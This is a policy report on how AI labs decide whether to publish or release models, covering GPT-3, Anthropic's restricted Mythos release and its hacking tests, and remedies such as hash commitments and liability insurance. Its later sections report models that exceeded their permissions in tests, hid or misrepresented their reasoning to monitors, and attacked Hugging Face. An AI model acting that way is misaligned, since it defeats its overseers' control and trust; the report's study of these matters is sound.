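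The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. The three estimates range from 2 to 25 months, and the one Cottier trusted most, 2 months, suggests that GPT-3 was hardly early. The 25-month and 2-month estimates use the same data, so they are not independent.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of the research project that included Cottier's study, concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power. They seemed to be held back by not knowing how useful large language models were and how reliably they improved with size. OpenAI's results supplied that knowledge, and a competitor could act on it without the weights or the code.

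People who were there partly support this. One researcher who had trained large language models at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had led others to move in the same direction about a year sooner than they otherwise would have. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that the model added "an organizational push". The work would therefore have continued without GPT-3, probably with less support from management. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the later publicity and what competitors had heard privately.

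*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saves 8 per cent of the computing cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent. EleutherAI copied many of its settings from GPT-3, which may have saved it two weeks. Access to OpenAI's training code might have saved EleutherAI two months, but it might have saved Meta, which had more engineers, only two weeks. Meta needed about two years to produce a model as good as GPT-3 that outside researchers could obtain. A well-resourced competitor thus seems to gain most from learning that a project is worth the money, while a small group also needs instructions and funding for computing.

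OpenAI tried to limit the attention GPT-3 received by writing the paper in a way meant to avoid hype and by delaying publication, for about four months on Cottier's estimate. A senior member of staff later played down the delay, saying that "it's months, it doesn't really count", but also described the strain of waiting when another group might publish first. After OpenAI opened access to the model, users' demonstrations attracted the publicity that the paper had avoided and brought in customers.

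### Publishing progress without the method

Firms that keep their designs secret still need to show that they are making progress. Mathematics suits this purpose because outsiders can check a proof without seeing the system that produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

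According to Zvi, in the AI newsletter *AI #196*, Google responded by publicising proofs too, and Anthropic by announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He says Anthropic then cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof is easier for mathematicians to understand, and accepted proofs would bring a company prestige without revealing how it trained its model.

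OpenAI disclosed something closer to the method on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports how well the company's models predict text before any further training for particular tasks. The measurements use a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets.

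The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of a word). Lower values are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
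| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing mathematical problems |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on this and other measures, and to stay within it until they can monitor their models better. He accepted that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The disclosure also helps OpenAI by showing investors and recruits that its models are improving and by drawing attention to the measure it prefers. Under a common limit, slower companies could catch up with OpenAI but not overtake it.

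The figures may also help competitors in the way GPT-3 did. They don't show how to reach 0.76, but a rival that tracks its own progress now has reason to think the next improvement could be very valuable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, although he doesn't know which. That forecast could encourage caution or investment. Bostrom had listed openness about capabilities among the kinds of openness that might intensify a race.

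Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's numbers or compare them with other companies' numbers. Developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and only those with OpenAI's test sample can repeat the measurement. Microsoft had permission to use the sample and divides text the same way as OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's announcement that its own model scored 0.819. The measure also leaves out later training, which Zvi thinks accounted for almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

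Zvi urged Anthropic to publish equivalent figures, but he suggested that legal risk, rather than safety or trade secrets, might explain its silence. The company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December. If it published a new technical figure, investors could ask why the figure wasn't in its share prospectus. Publishing might earn its researchers credit but could also expose the company to a lawsuit.

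## When holding a model back is also good publicity

A firm can advertise a model without selling it to everyone. OpenAI became better known by withholding GPT-2 in 2019. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at breaking into computers for general release. Critics replied that such a warning is also very effective advertising.

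### Mythos, from leak to wider release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models. In March a draft blog post about Mythos leaked because someone had misconfigured the company's publishing software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning of models that would exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

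Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) restricted the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

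Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

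The company said it restricted access because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. It expected other developers, perhaps including some with no commitment to safety, to build similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to repair important software before then. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model.

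Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. It judged that the risks covered by the policy, such as help with biological weapons, remained low. A company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out the footnote. But because no rule had required the restriction, outsiders had no stated threshold for judging when it should end.

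Anthropic released two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, according to a timeline on the unofficial site mythos.one. Version 5.1 of each followed in September. The site's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that the two 5.1 versions are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model. Mythos 5.1 answers more of these requests but is open only to vetted organisations. The site gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview.

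On 6 October Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them, turning what had been an emergency restriction into a regular way of selling the model.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". As a competitor he had reason to say so, but others with less at stake made the same complaint. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson says Altman used the same tactic himself when he warned in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk. She cites research going back to the 1940s that found people can be more persuasive if they admit weaknesses in their case, especially to an educated or sceptical audience. She adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the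 public and had promoted its warning with a slick video. But she concedes that without access to the model, outsiders could hardly judge how far the company was exaggerating.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and failures, can also be good publicity. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that they look like compulsory safety labels, although companies publish them by choice. It cites a much-repeated story about GPT-4. OpenAI told the story in that model's system card but didn't mention the human prompts and interventions behind it. Leaving out such help makes a model seem more dangerous and more capable.

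Some critics object to how companies talk about danger in the first place. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told an interviewer for New Humanist's *How AI prevents progress* (2024) that the industry and the media often present AI as a strange new mind that will surpass or threaten people. She regards AI as a mirror of human data. In her view, people lose power to the institutions that decide to replace them with machines, and talk of a threatening mind draws attention away from those institutions. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed. Such a story also makes the product seem impressive, and it makes the few companies that claim to be building a superhuman mind the obvious experts on controlling it.

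Vallor supported her view with mistakes that models made in 2024, such as proposing several river crossings for a man who only had to take a goat across. Those mistakes are weak evidence about the models of 2026, and a program doesn't need a mind to break into a network. Neither objection affects her point about institutions, because a company still decides who gets the program and who pays for it. In *AI’s existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) conclude from companies' warnings about their own products that the public that pays for AI should demand more in return than promises of economic growth.

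Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings attract people. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996) that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes. So a warning can act as an advertisement even if its writer meant to put people off. The experiment cannot show that this happened with Mythos. A viewer risks almost nothing by choosing a programme, whereas a bank can test security software before paying for it. Viewers' interest also cannot reveal a company's motives, because a true warning may attract as many people as a false one.

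### How much a refusal to release reveals

In the account of the release decision used so far, a firm compares its private gain from release, G, with a share s of the net effect on others, B − H. If withholding brings publicity worth W to the firm, it will release the model only when

G + s(B − H) > W.

The publicity a firm gets for withholding a model can make its decision better or worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm counts a tenth of the harm or good that release does others. If release would bring the firm 20 and do others a net harm of 150, the firm values release at 20 − 15 = 5, so without publicity it releases a harmful model. If withholding brings publicity worth 10, it holds the model back, which is better for everyone else. If release would instead bring the firm only 5 and do others a net good of 30, the firm values release at 5 + 3 = 8, and the same publicity leads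 it to withhold a useful model.

An outsider who sees only that the firm has withheld a model must therefore ask how often it would withhold a harmless one. Let d be the chance that it withholds a dangerous model and h the chance that it withholds a harmless one. If the outsider starts out thinking that danger is as likely as not, the chance of danger after the announcement is

d / (d + h).

With assumed rates of 80 per cent for d and 30 per cent for h, this comes to 73 per cent. If the prospect of publicity raises h to 70 per cent, it falls to 53 per cent, and the outsider learns almost nothing from the announcement. The last column of the table adds an outside test, which is assumed to flag 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones as dangerous.

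| How the firm behaves | Chance of danger if it withholds | Chance of danger if it releases | Chance of danger if it withholds and the outside test reports danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds 80% of dangerous and 30% of harmless models | 73% | 22% | 96% |
| Withholds 80% of dangerous and 70% of harmless models | 53% | 40% | 91% |

If the firm habitually withholds models for publicity, its releases also become less reassuring. When it withholds few harmless models, learning that a model was released lowers the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 50 to 22 per cent. When it withholds most harmless models, the estimate falls only to 40 per cent.

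The outside test nearly removes the difference between the two firms. An outsider with good independent evidence about the model can mostly stop worrying about why the firm made its announcement, as long as the testers' mistakes do not depend on the firm's claims.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

A company that gives up a lot of money by withholding a model is less likely to be doing it for show. The $100 million of credits was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Mint reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion the day before the announcement, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, it took in $100 million in a little over a day. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it paid only for the computing behind them, and they introduced large customers to a model that would later cost five times as much as its predecessor,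 Claude Opus.

Anthropic gave up more in sales to everyone else, though how much is hard to estimate. According to mythos.one, leaked material described Mythos as needing much more computing power than Opus. Suppose it needed five times as much per token and Anthropic's machines were already fully occupied. Each machine would then bring in the same revenue running either model, and restricting Mythos would cost the company nothing. If Anthropic had spare machines, it lost income from every customer it turned away. Either way, any loss from keeping this class of model off the general market lasted only nine weeks.

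The revenue the company gave up by holding the model back is therefore weak evidence that it was sincere. That doesn't show bad faith either, because a company can take a sensible precaution that happens to cost it little.

### What outsiders measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

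The institute's other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, which represented industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part.

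ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that about a month later a newer version completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on the company network precisely. The industrial result is clearer because no model had finished that simulation before.

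The test networks were easier targets than most real ones because no security staff defended them and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in, but the Institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

University researchers added evidence about a different skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, describe the results in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. One test, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Mythos gained full control of that component in 21 cases. Only one other model gained full control, in two cases and with the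 help of special software. Anthropic ran its own models through the test, but the university researchers checked the results.

Another test gives a model two hours for each of 898 flaws. Mythos succeeded on 157 through the intended flaw, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 15. But Mythos still failed more than four times out of five, and the testers had switched off some standard defences.

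This evidence makes the warning hard to dismiss as empty, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to hold the model back. The harm from release also depends on how many attackers would have used the model and how quickly they could have found a substitute, and nobody measured either. The benefit depends on how many defenders outside Glasswing would have used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

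### What rivals did, and what followed the release

On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would give it only to a small group of companies. Altman's company was preparing to do much the same thing he criticised. This weakens his criticism of the restriction itself, though he could still object to how Anthropic had promoted it.

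Mint gives more weight to Google's decision to join Glasswing, because Google competes directly with Anthropic and would not normally help advertise its model. But Google also owns a browser and an operating system that attackers might target, and members got early access and free credits. If Google thought there was even a small chance that Mythos would find serious flaws in its products, it had enough reason to join. A competitor might also copy a restriction because the restriction had attracted customers. Rivals' behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for the warning than the tests are.

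Anthropic made some of its claims checkable. The three flaws it described in detail had already been repaired, so others could examine them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw, but once the company publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it had the finding in April. This lets a company keep dangerous details private and still establish that it found a flaw first. A company that had invented its findings could not later produce descriptions of real flaws that matched its hashes.

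WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor's blog, gives second-hand figures from an update of 22 May: Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the people responsible for the software, who had patched 97 of them, or 6 per cent. If those figures are right, giving everyone the unrestricted model that month would have helped attackers find flaws that were still open, and the nine weeks probably did not give defenders enough time to finish. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 18 days after the update, so it must have relied mainly on safeguards that block dangerous requests.

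As with GPT-2, an uneventful period since June would not show that the danger had been exaggerated, since the safeguards may have worked. The order of events is more informative. Anthropic said in April that it would release models of this class after developing safeguards. It then released one with safeguards and kept the less restricted version for vetted users. This matches its stated reasons, but a company that wanted to sell the same model at two levels of access would do the same.

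The evidence is consistent with both a real danger and a commercial benefit to Anthropic from holding the model back. Mint calls the head start for defenders sensible but also notes how much Anthropic stood to gain from it.

### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

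Most customers want a model to write text or ordinary code, not to attack networks. Blocking that use therefore gives up little revenue and, if the block holds, removes much of the danger. Because OpenAI gives up so little, outsiders can infer little about its motives from the restriction, but the public loses less than it would if the company withheld the whole model. Anthropic reached nearly the same arrangement with Fable and Mythos, after first limiting access to its partners.

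OpenAI gave up more with its other decision. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the company had dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

This decision is harder to explain as marketing than Anthropic's was with Glasswing. The news came from a newspaper, and OpenAI had no partners to announce and no restricted version to sell. The product had failed OpenAI's own tests, and the company gave up a release it had already scheduled. Self-interest alone might still explain the decision, because customers are unlikely to trust software that exceeds its instructions and may sue if it damages their systems.

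### The warnings of November 2026

Two months later, the warnings came from employees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far stronger than the public ones and that testers found difficult or even impossible to control. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release such models. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

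Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. A company is unlikely to publicize that accusation to promote itself, so the report is harder to dismiss as marketing than an official announcement. It is weaker evidence in other ways. The sources are anonymous, the article does not say how many work for each company, and "many employees" could mean a small part of the staff. Outsiders also have no test results for these models to check the sources' claims against.

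OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Mills reports them, the companies do not dispute the employees' description of the models, but they also give no limit at which they would stop.

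The report also provides a small test of whether fear attracts investors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning the article appeared. Share prices move for many reasons and nobody has shown that the article caused the fall, but investors evidently did not rush to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that Anthropic's share prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to its business. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listing is poor evidence that Anthropic was using the risk as marketing or that it believed in it.

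Some of the people who spoke to Mills favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. A company that did this would give up much less than one that stopped using the model, because it could still use the model for research and publicise the results. Anthropic did so with its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which relied on an unreleased version of Claude. The public would be safer from criminals who wanted to misuse the model, but would still be at risk if the model itself escaped control. As Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already carried out the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

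## Proposals to reward restraint and charge for risk

Anthropic and OpenAI could gain publicity, and even customers, from models they held back, but a researcher who holds back a paper usually gains nothing and may lose the credit to a rival. Some proposals would let researchers prove what they had found without publishing it, or pay them to wait. Others would make risky work more expensive, so that researchers and funders take account of the harm it might do to others.

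### Sealed deposits

The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed deposits since 1735. An author writes up a discovery, seals it in an envelope and sends it to the Academy, which records the date and returns a receipt. Under the Academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the purpose is to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. A deposit carries none of the legal rights of a patent. The author can take the envelope back or, after two years, ask a commission to open it. After 100 years the Academy may open it on its own initiative.

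Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, writing in Pour la Science (2013), count more than 18,000 deposits by 2012, only a small fraction of which depositors asked to open or withdraw. Carosella and Buser suggest that a deposit mattered to its author only if somebody else claimed the discovery first. Some depositors had other reasons for secrecy. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited a method for training soldiers to hit moving targets because he wanted only the French army to benefit from it.

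A deposit can establish a date for a result that is wrong. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N rays. He published 14 notes in 1903 and 1904, and had deposited sealed envelopes with similar titles at the Academy weeks or months before four of them. The American physicist Robert Wood then visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, but Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. Other physicists soon lost interest, and nobody asked the Academy to open Blondlot's envelopes.

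A correct result can also go unnoticed for decades, and a researcher who needs a job cannot wait that long for recognition. Jeannin (2005) describes a letter that the chemist William Ramsay deposited in July 1894, suggesting that air contained an unknown element. Ramsay and Lord Rayleigh proved this a year later and named the element argon. The letter remained unknown until 2004, but Ramsay didn't need it because he had published. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, deposited his work on randomly moving particles in February 1940 and died a few months later. The Academy opened the envelope in 2000, and mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer.

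The practice continues, with about 50 deposits a year according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

### Hash commitments

A researcher can now get the same kind of proof without an archive, by publishing a cryptographic hash. Anthropic used this method for software flaws that it could not yet describe. The researcher joins a long random string, r, to the text of the paper, m, and calculates a short code from the two:

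c = hash(r followed by m).

The researcher publishes only the code c, somewhere that reliably records the date. To claim priority later, they reveal r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Changing even a comma in the paper would produce a different code. If the hash function is sound, there is no practical way to find another text that gives the same code, so the researcher cannot rewrite the paper after seeing a rival's.

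The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose a physicist in 1940 had committed to one sentence giving carbon's absorption of neutrons to three digits. A rival who guessed the wording could calculate the code for each of the 1,000 possible values and see which one matched. If the physicist had added a random 128-bit string, the rival would also have to guess the string, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years.

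When the researcher reveals the text, the hash proves that whoever published the hash had that text at the time. It doesn't prove that the result is correct or useful, or that this person discovered it. Someone could also publish hashes of ten conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. The French Academy makes this harder by limiting each author to two deposits a year. A public register of each researcher's hashes would also help, because colleagues could ask what the unopened ones contained.

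Colleagues also have to accept the claim. In December 1846 the American Charles Jackson sent the Academy a sealed account of using ether to prevent pain. The Academy opened it the following month and later relied on it in awarding him a prize, though it gave another to his rival William Morton. But under a French patent law of 1844, a sealed deposit opened after someone else had applied for a patent did not count as an earlier claim. A hash would likewise be worth more to a researcher if journals and hiring committees announced in advance that they would accept it.

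Even partial recognition could change a decision. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, a researcher with an exaggerated fear of being scooped expected to lose 2.7 units of credit, and would wait only if the delay would spare others more than 27 units of harm. If colleagues restored half of the lost credit after seeing the hash, the expected loss would fall to 1.35 units and the threshold to 13.5. The researcher would then accept a delay that prevented 15 units of harm.

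### An institution that holds papers back

A paper's hash can establish its date without anyone else reading the paper. In 2018 a group of AI and security researchers went further and suggested that institutions could withhold a risky AI paper until somebody had developed safety measures or a secure way to deploy the technology. The paper's authors would still get credit for the work and keep their claim to priority. The group based the idea on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and offered it as a subject for further study, without a detailed design.

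Such an institution would resemble Gregory Breit's wartime committee, which promised physicists their original dates. Its reviewers could also read the paper and tell a university that the work was correct and important without revealing its contents, which a hash cannot do. That would help a young researcher looking for a job more than a date would.

Somebody would have to pay the reviewers, protect a collection of papers that criminals and foreign governments might want to steal, and decide when to release each paper. Unlike most software flaws, a method for imitating voices may never have a complete fix, so the institution could hold such a paper indefinitely. Setting a fixed date to reconsider each case would at least require the institution to give new reasons for waiting.

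Like Crootof, the 2018 group wanted anyone who restricts openness to give their reasons publicly, in case the real motive was commercial. An independent reviewer could check those reasons against the paper, which outsiders usually cannot do when a company withholds its own work.

### Credit for publishing part of the work

Some researchers have earned credit for a paper while withholding its most dangerous details. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence. Smith and Sandbrink note that the editors and authors had consulted several branches of the US government. The authors' names appeared on the papers, and other scientists learned that the toxin existed. But readers could not use the sequence to check the finding, so they had to rely more than usual on the authors and reviewers.

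Wittmann and colleagues did more to help readers who needed the withheld material when they published a 2025 paper in *Science* on AI protein design and the screening software that DNA makers use to catch dangerous orders. The data are available in tiers, with stricter checks on people who ask for the more hazardous parts. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, handles the requests. The 2012 plan to redact the bird flu papers failed partly because no agency would take on that job.

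Smith and Sandbrink propose making such arrangements routine through repositories that control access. A repository would give each restricted dataset or program a permanent public description that other papers could cite, so its creators would receive credit even from scientists who had not seen the contents. Peer reviewers could see the files during review, and later users would face checks that depended on how dangerous the files were. Harvard's Dataverse already lets researchers restrict files while keeping their descriptions searchable.

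Access rules can be too strict or unfair. Researchers have criticised dbGaP, a database of genetic and medical information, for needlessly difficult access procedures. A repository that trusts only institutions with a long record of good conduct might exclude capable scientists in poorer countries.

Smith and Sandbrink also point out that someone with badly documented or fabricated data could invent a security concern to avoid scrutiny. They therefore want an independent check before a paper earns credit for withheld material. They suggest publishing a checksum, a short string calculated from a file, alongside the analysis code. A checksum can show that a file is unchanged, but a reviewer still has to check whether its data are genuine.

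### Conditions on funding

All these arrangements begin after someone has produced the dangerous result, whereas a funder can set conditions before the work starts. Journals can refuse a paper once the work is done, but they seldom do so on biosecurity grounds. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which none of 127 life sciences journals reported doing so.

Research funders often ask applicants how their work will benefit society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that this gives applicants little incentive to mention possible harms. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", which it describes as benefits. An applicant who discloses a serious risk may therefore look weaker than a competitor who omits the same risk.

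University ethics boards do not fill this gap. Under US rules, they review risks to study participants and are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Much AI research has no human participants, and many boards therefore decline to review it.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release grants until successful applicants had completed the review. Each applicant submits a short statement of the project's main risks to society, the principles for reducing them and how the research design applies those principles. The institute first selects proposals on merit. A panel from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science then reads the statements and can suggest changes, new collaborators or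 further discussion.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large grant and 29 per cent of the small ones. Dual use was among the four problems it raised most often, along with harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and failure to involve a wide enough range of people. In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to submit future projects to it, and in interviews researchers asked for more guidance on thinking through the risks.

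Researchers' willingness to accept the requirement again is encouraging, especially since biologists and AI researchers often worry that reviews will delay them. But those who hope for another grant may be reluctant to criticise the process that releases the money. The 58 per cent figure also measures influence on design, which could mean a new collaborator or a more varied dataset. It does not show that anyone withheld a dangerous result or that the changes prevented harm.

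Few researchers would give up a grant to avoid the review. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

The European Union has applied a similar condition on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* explains that the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme included an ethics review of every proposal under consideration for funding. Applicants filled in a checklist and wrote a longer annex only if they declared a problem. The extra paperwork gave them a reason to declare none, so the check by outside experts mattered. At least two experts screened many of the proposals, and serious cases received a fuller assessment.

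Funding conditions have little effect on a company that pays for its own research. Funders also set them before anyone knows the results, so a panel may approve a project that looks harmless but produces something dangerous. A funder could deal with this second problem by holding back part of the grant until the researchers agree on a plan for releasing the results, and by requiring them to report unexpected dangers before they publish.

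### Paying people to wait

Leo Szilard proposed in 1939 that physicists who withheld papers should receive extra pay from a special fund. A modern fund could award prizes for the same purpose. In this report's first illustration, the researcher valued publication at 4, after counting a tenth of the net harm to others. A prize of 5 for withholding would have been enough to prevent a release that left the world 50 worse off.

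The prize could also encourage people to produce dangerous results. A researcher who could create one at a cost of 3 would gain 2 by collecting the prize for hiding it. Others might exaggerate ordinary results, as some people did with curl's bug bounty. A fund could reduce both problems by paying only for results from projects it had approved beforehand and by having experts read the work, but those experts would then also know the secret.

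A prize committee could judge the work more reliably if it waited, because it could see whether defenders had used the time. But delay lowers the value of a prize. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a prize paid in ten years is worth about 60 per cent of the same prize paid today, and a researcher on a short contract may need the money or recognition much sooner.

The fund would also have to decide what to do if a rival published first. Suppose it paid the prize only if the result stayed secret for six months, and the chance of a rival publishing in that time was 45 per cent, as in the earlier example. The prize of 5 would then be worth 2.75 on average, less than the 4 the researcher would get by publishing at once. To persuade researchers to wait, the fund would therefore have to pay those who did, even if a rival's release made their waiting useless.

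### Insurance and liability for risky research

Governments could make people pay for the risks they create instead of rewarding them for holding back. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed this for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, and Farquhar and colleagues published a fuller version the following year. They wanted specialists to estimate only the risk of an experiment and convert it into a price. A funder would add that price to the cost of the grant and then judge, as usual, whether the science was worth the total.

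Suppose a project costs $500,000 and has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the funder should ask whether the project is worth $1.5 million. If better equipment would cut the chance of an accident to one in 100,000, the expected damage would fall to $100,000, and the laboratory would have a financial reason to spend up to $900,000 on the equipment.

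One way to set the price is to hold laboratories liable for accidents, even without proof of negligence, and require them to buy insurance. Liability alone would not be enough, because a laboratory cannot pay more than it owns. A university with assets of $1 billion would lose at most a tenth of the $10 billion in this example, so its expected loss would be $100,000 rather than $1 million. An insurer with more money could cover a larger share and would charge a premium to match.

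Insurers would also have a commercial reason to estimate the risk carefully, since they would lose customers if they set premiums too high and lose money on claims if they set them too low. They could offer lower premiums to laboratories that adopted better safety measures. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making laboratories pay the first part of any claim, so that insured researchers do not become careless. They also suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports an accident, because laboratories might otherwise hide accidents that others could learn from.

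Governments have tried something similar with nuclear power. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of private nuclear plants strictly liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Later versions required the operators to share more than $10 billion in further costs. But the operators did not have to set that money aside, so a major accident could threaten the finances of the whole industry.

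A pandemic could cost far more than any insurer can pay. Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept that the law might have to cap liability, and argue that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. But premiums could then leave out most of the expected harm. If an accident with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening would cost $5 trillion, the expected damage is $500 million. With liability capped at $10 billion, a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss would be $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the expected damage.

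Insurers also might not take part. The market would be small, and modelling the risk might cost more than the business could earn. NTI (2018), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, reported another obstacle after experts met in London. Insurers had no agreed safety standards for deciding which laboratories qualified, so a requirement to meet such standards probably would not emerge. NTI proposed bringing scientists and insurers together in 2019 to begin work on the standards.

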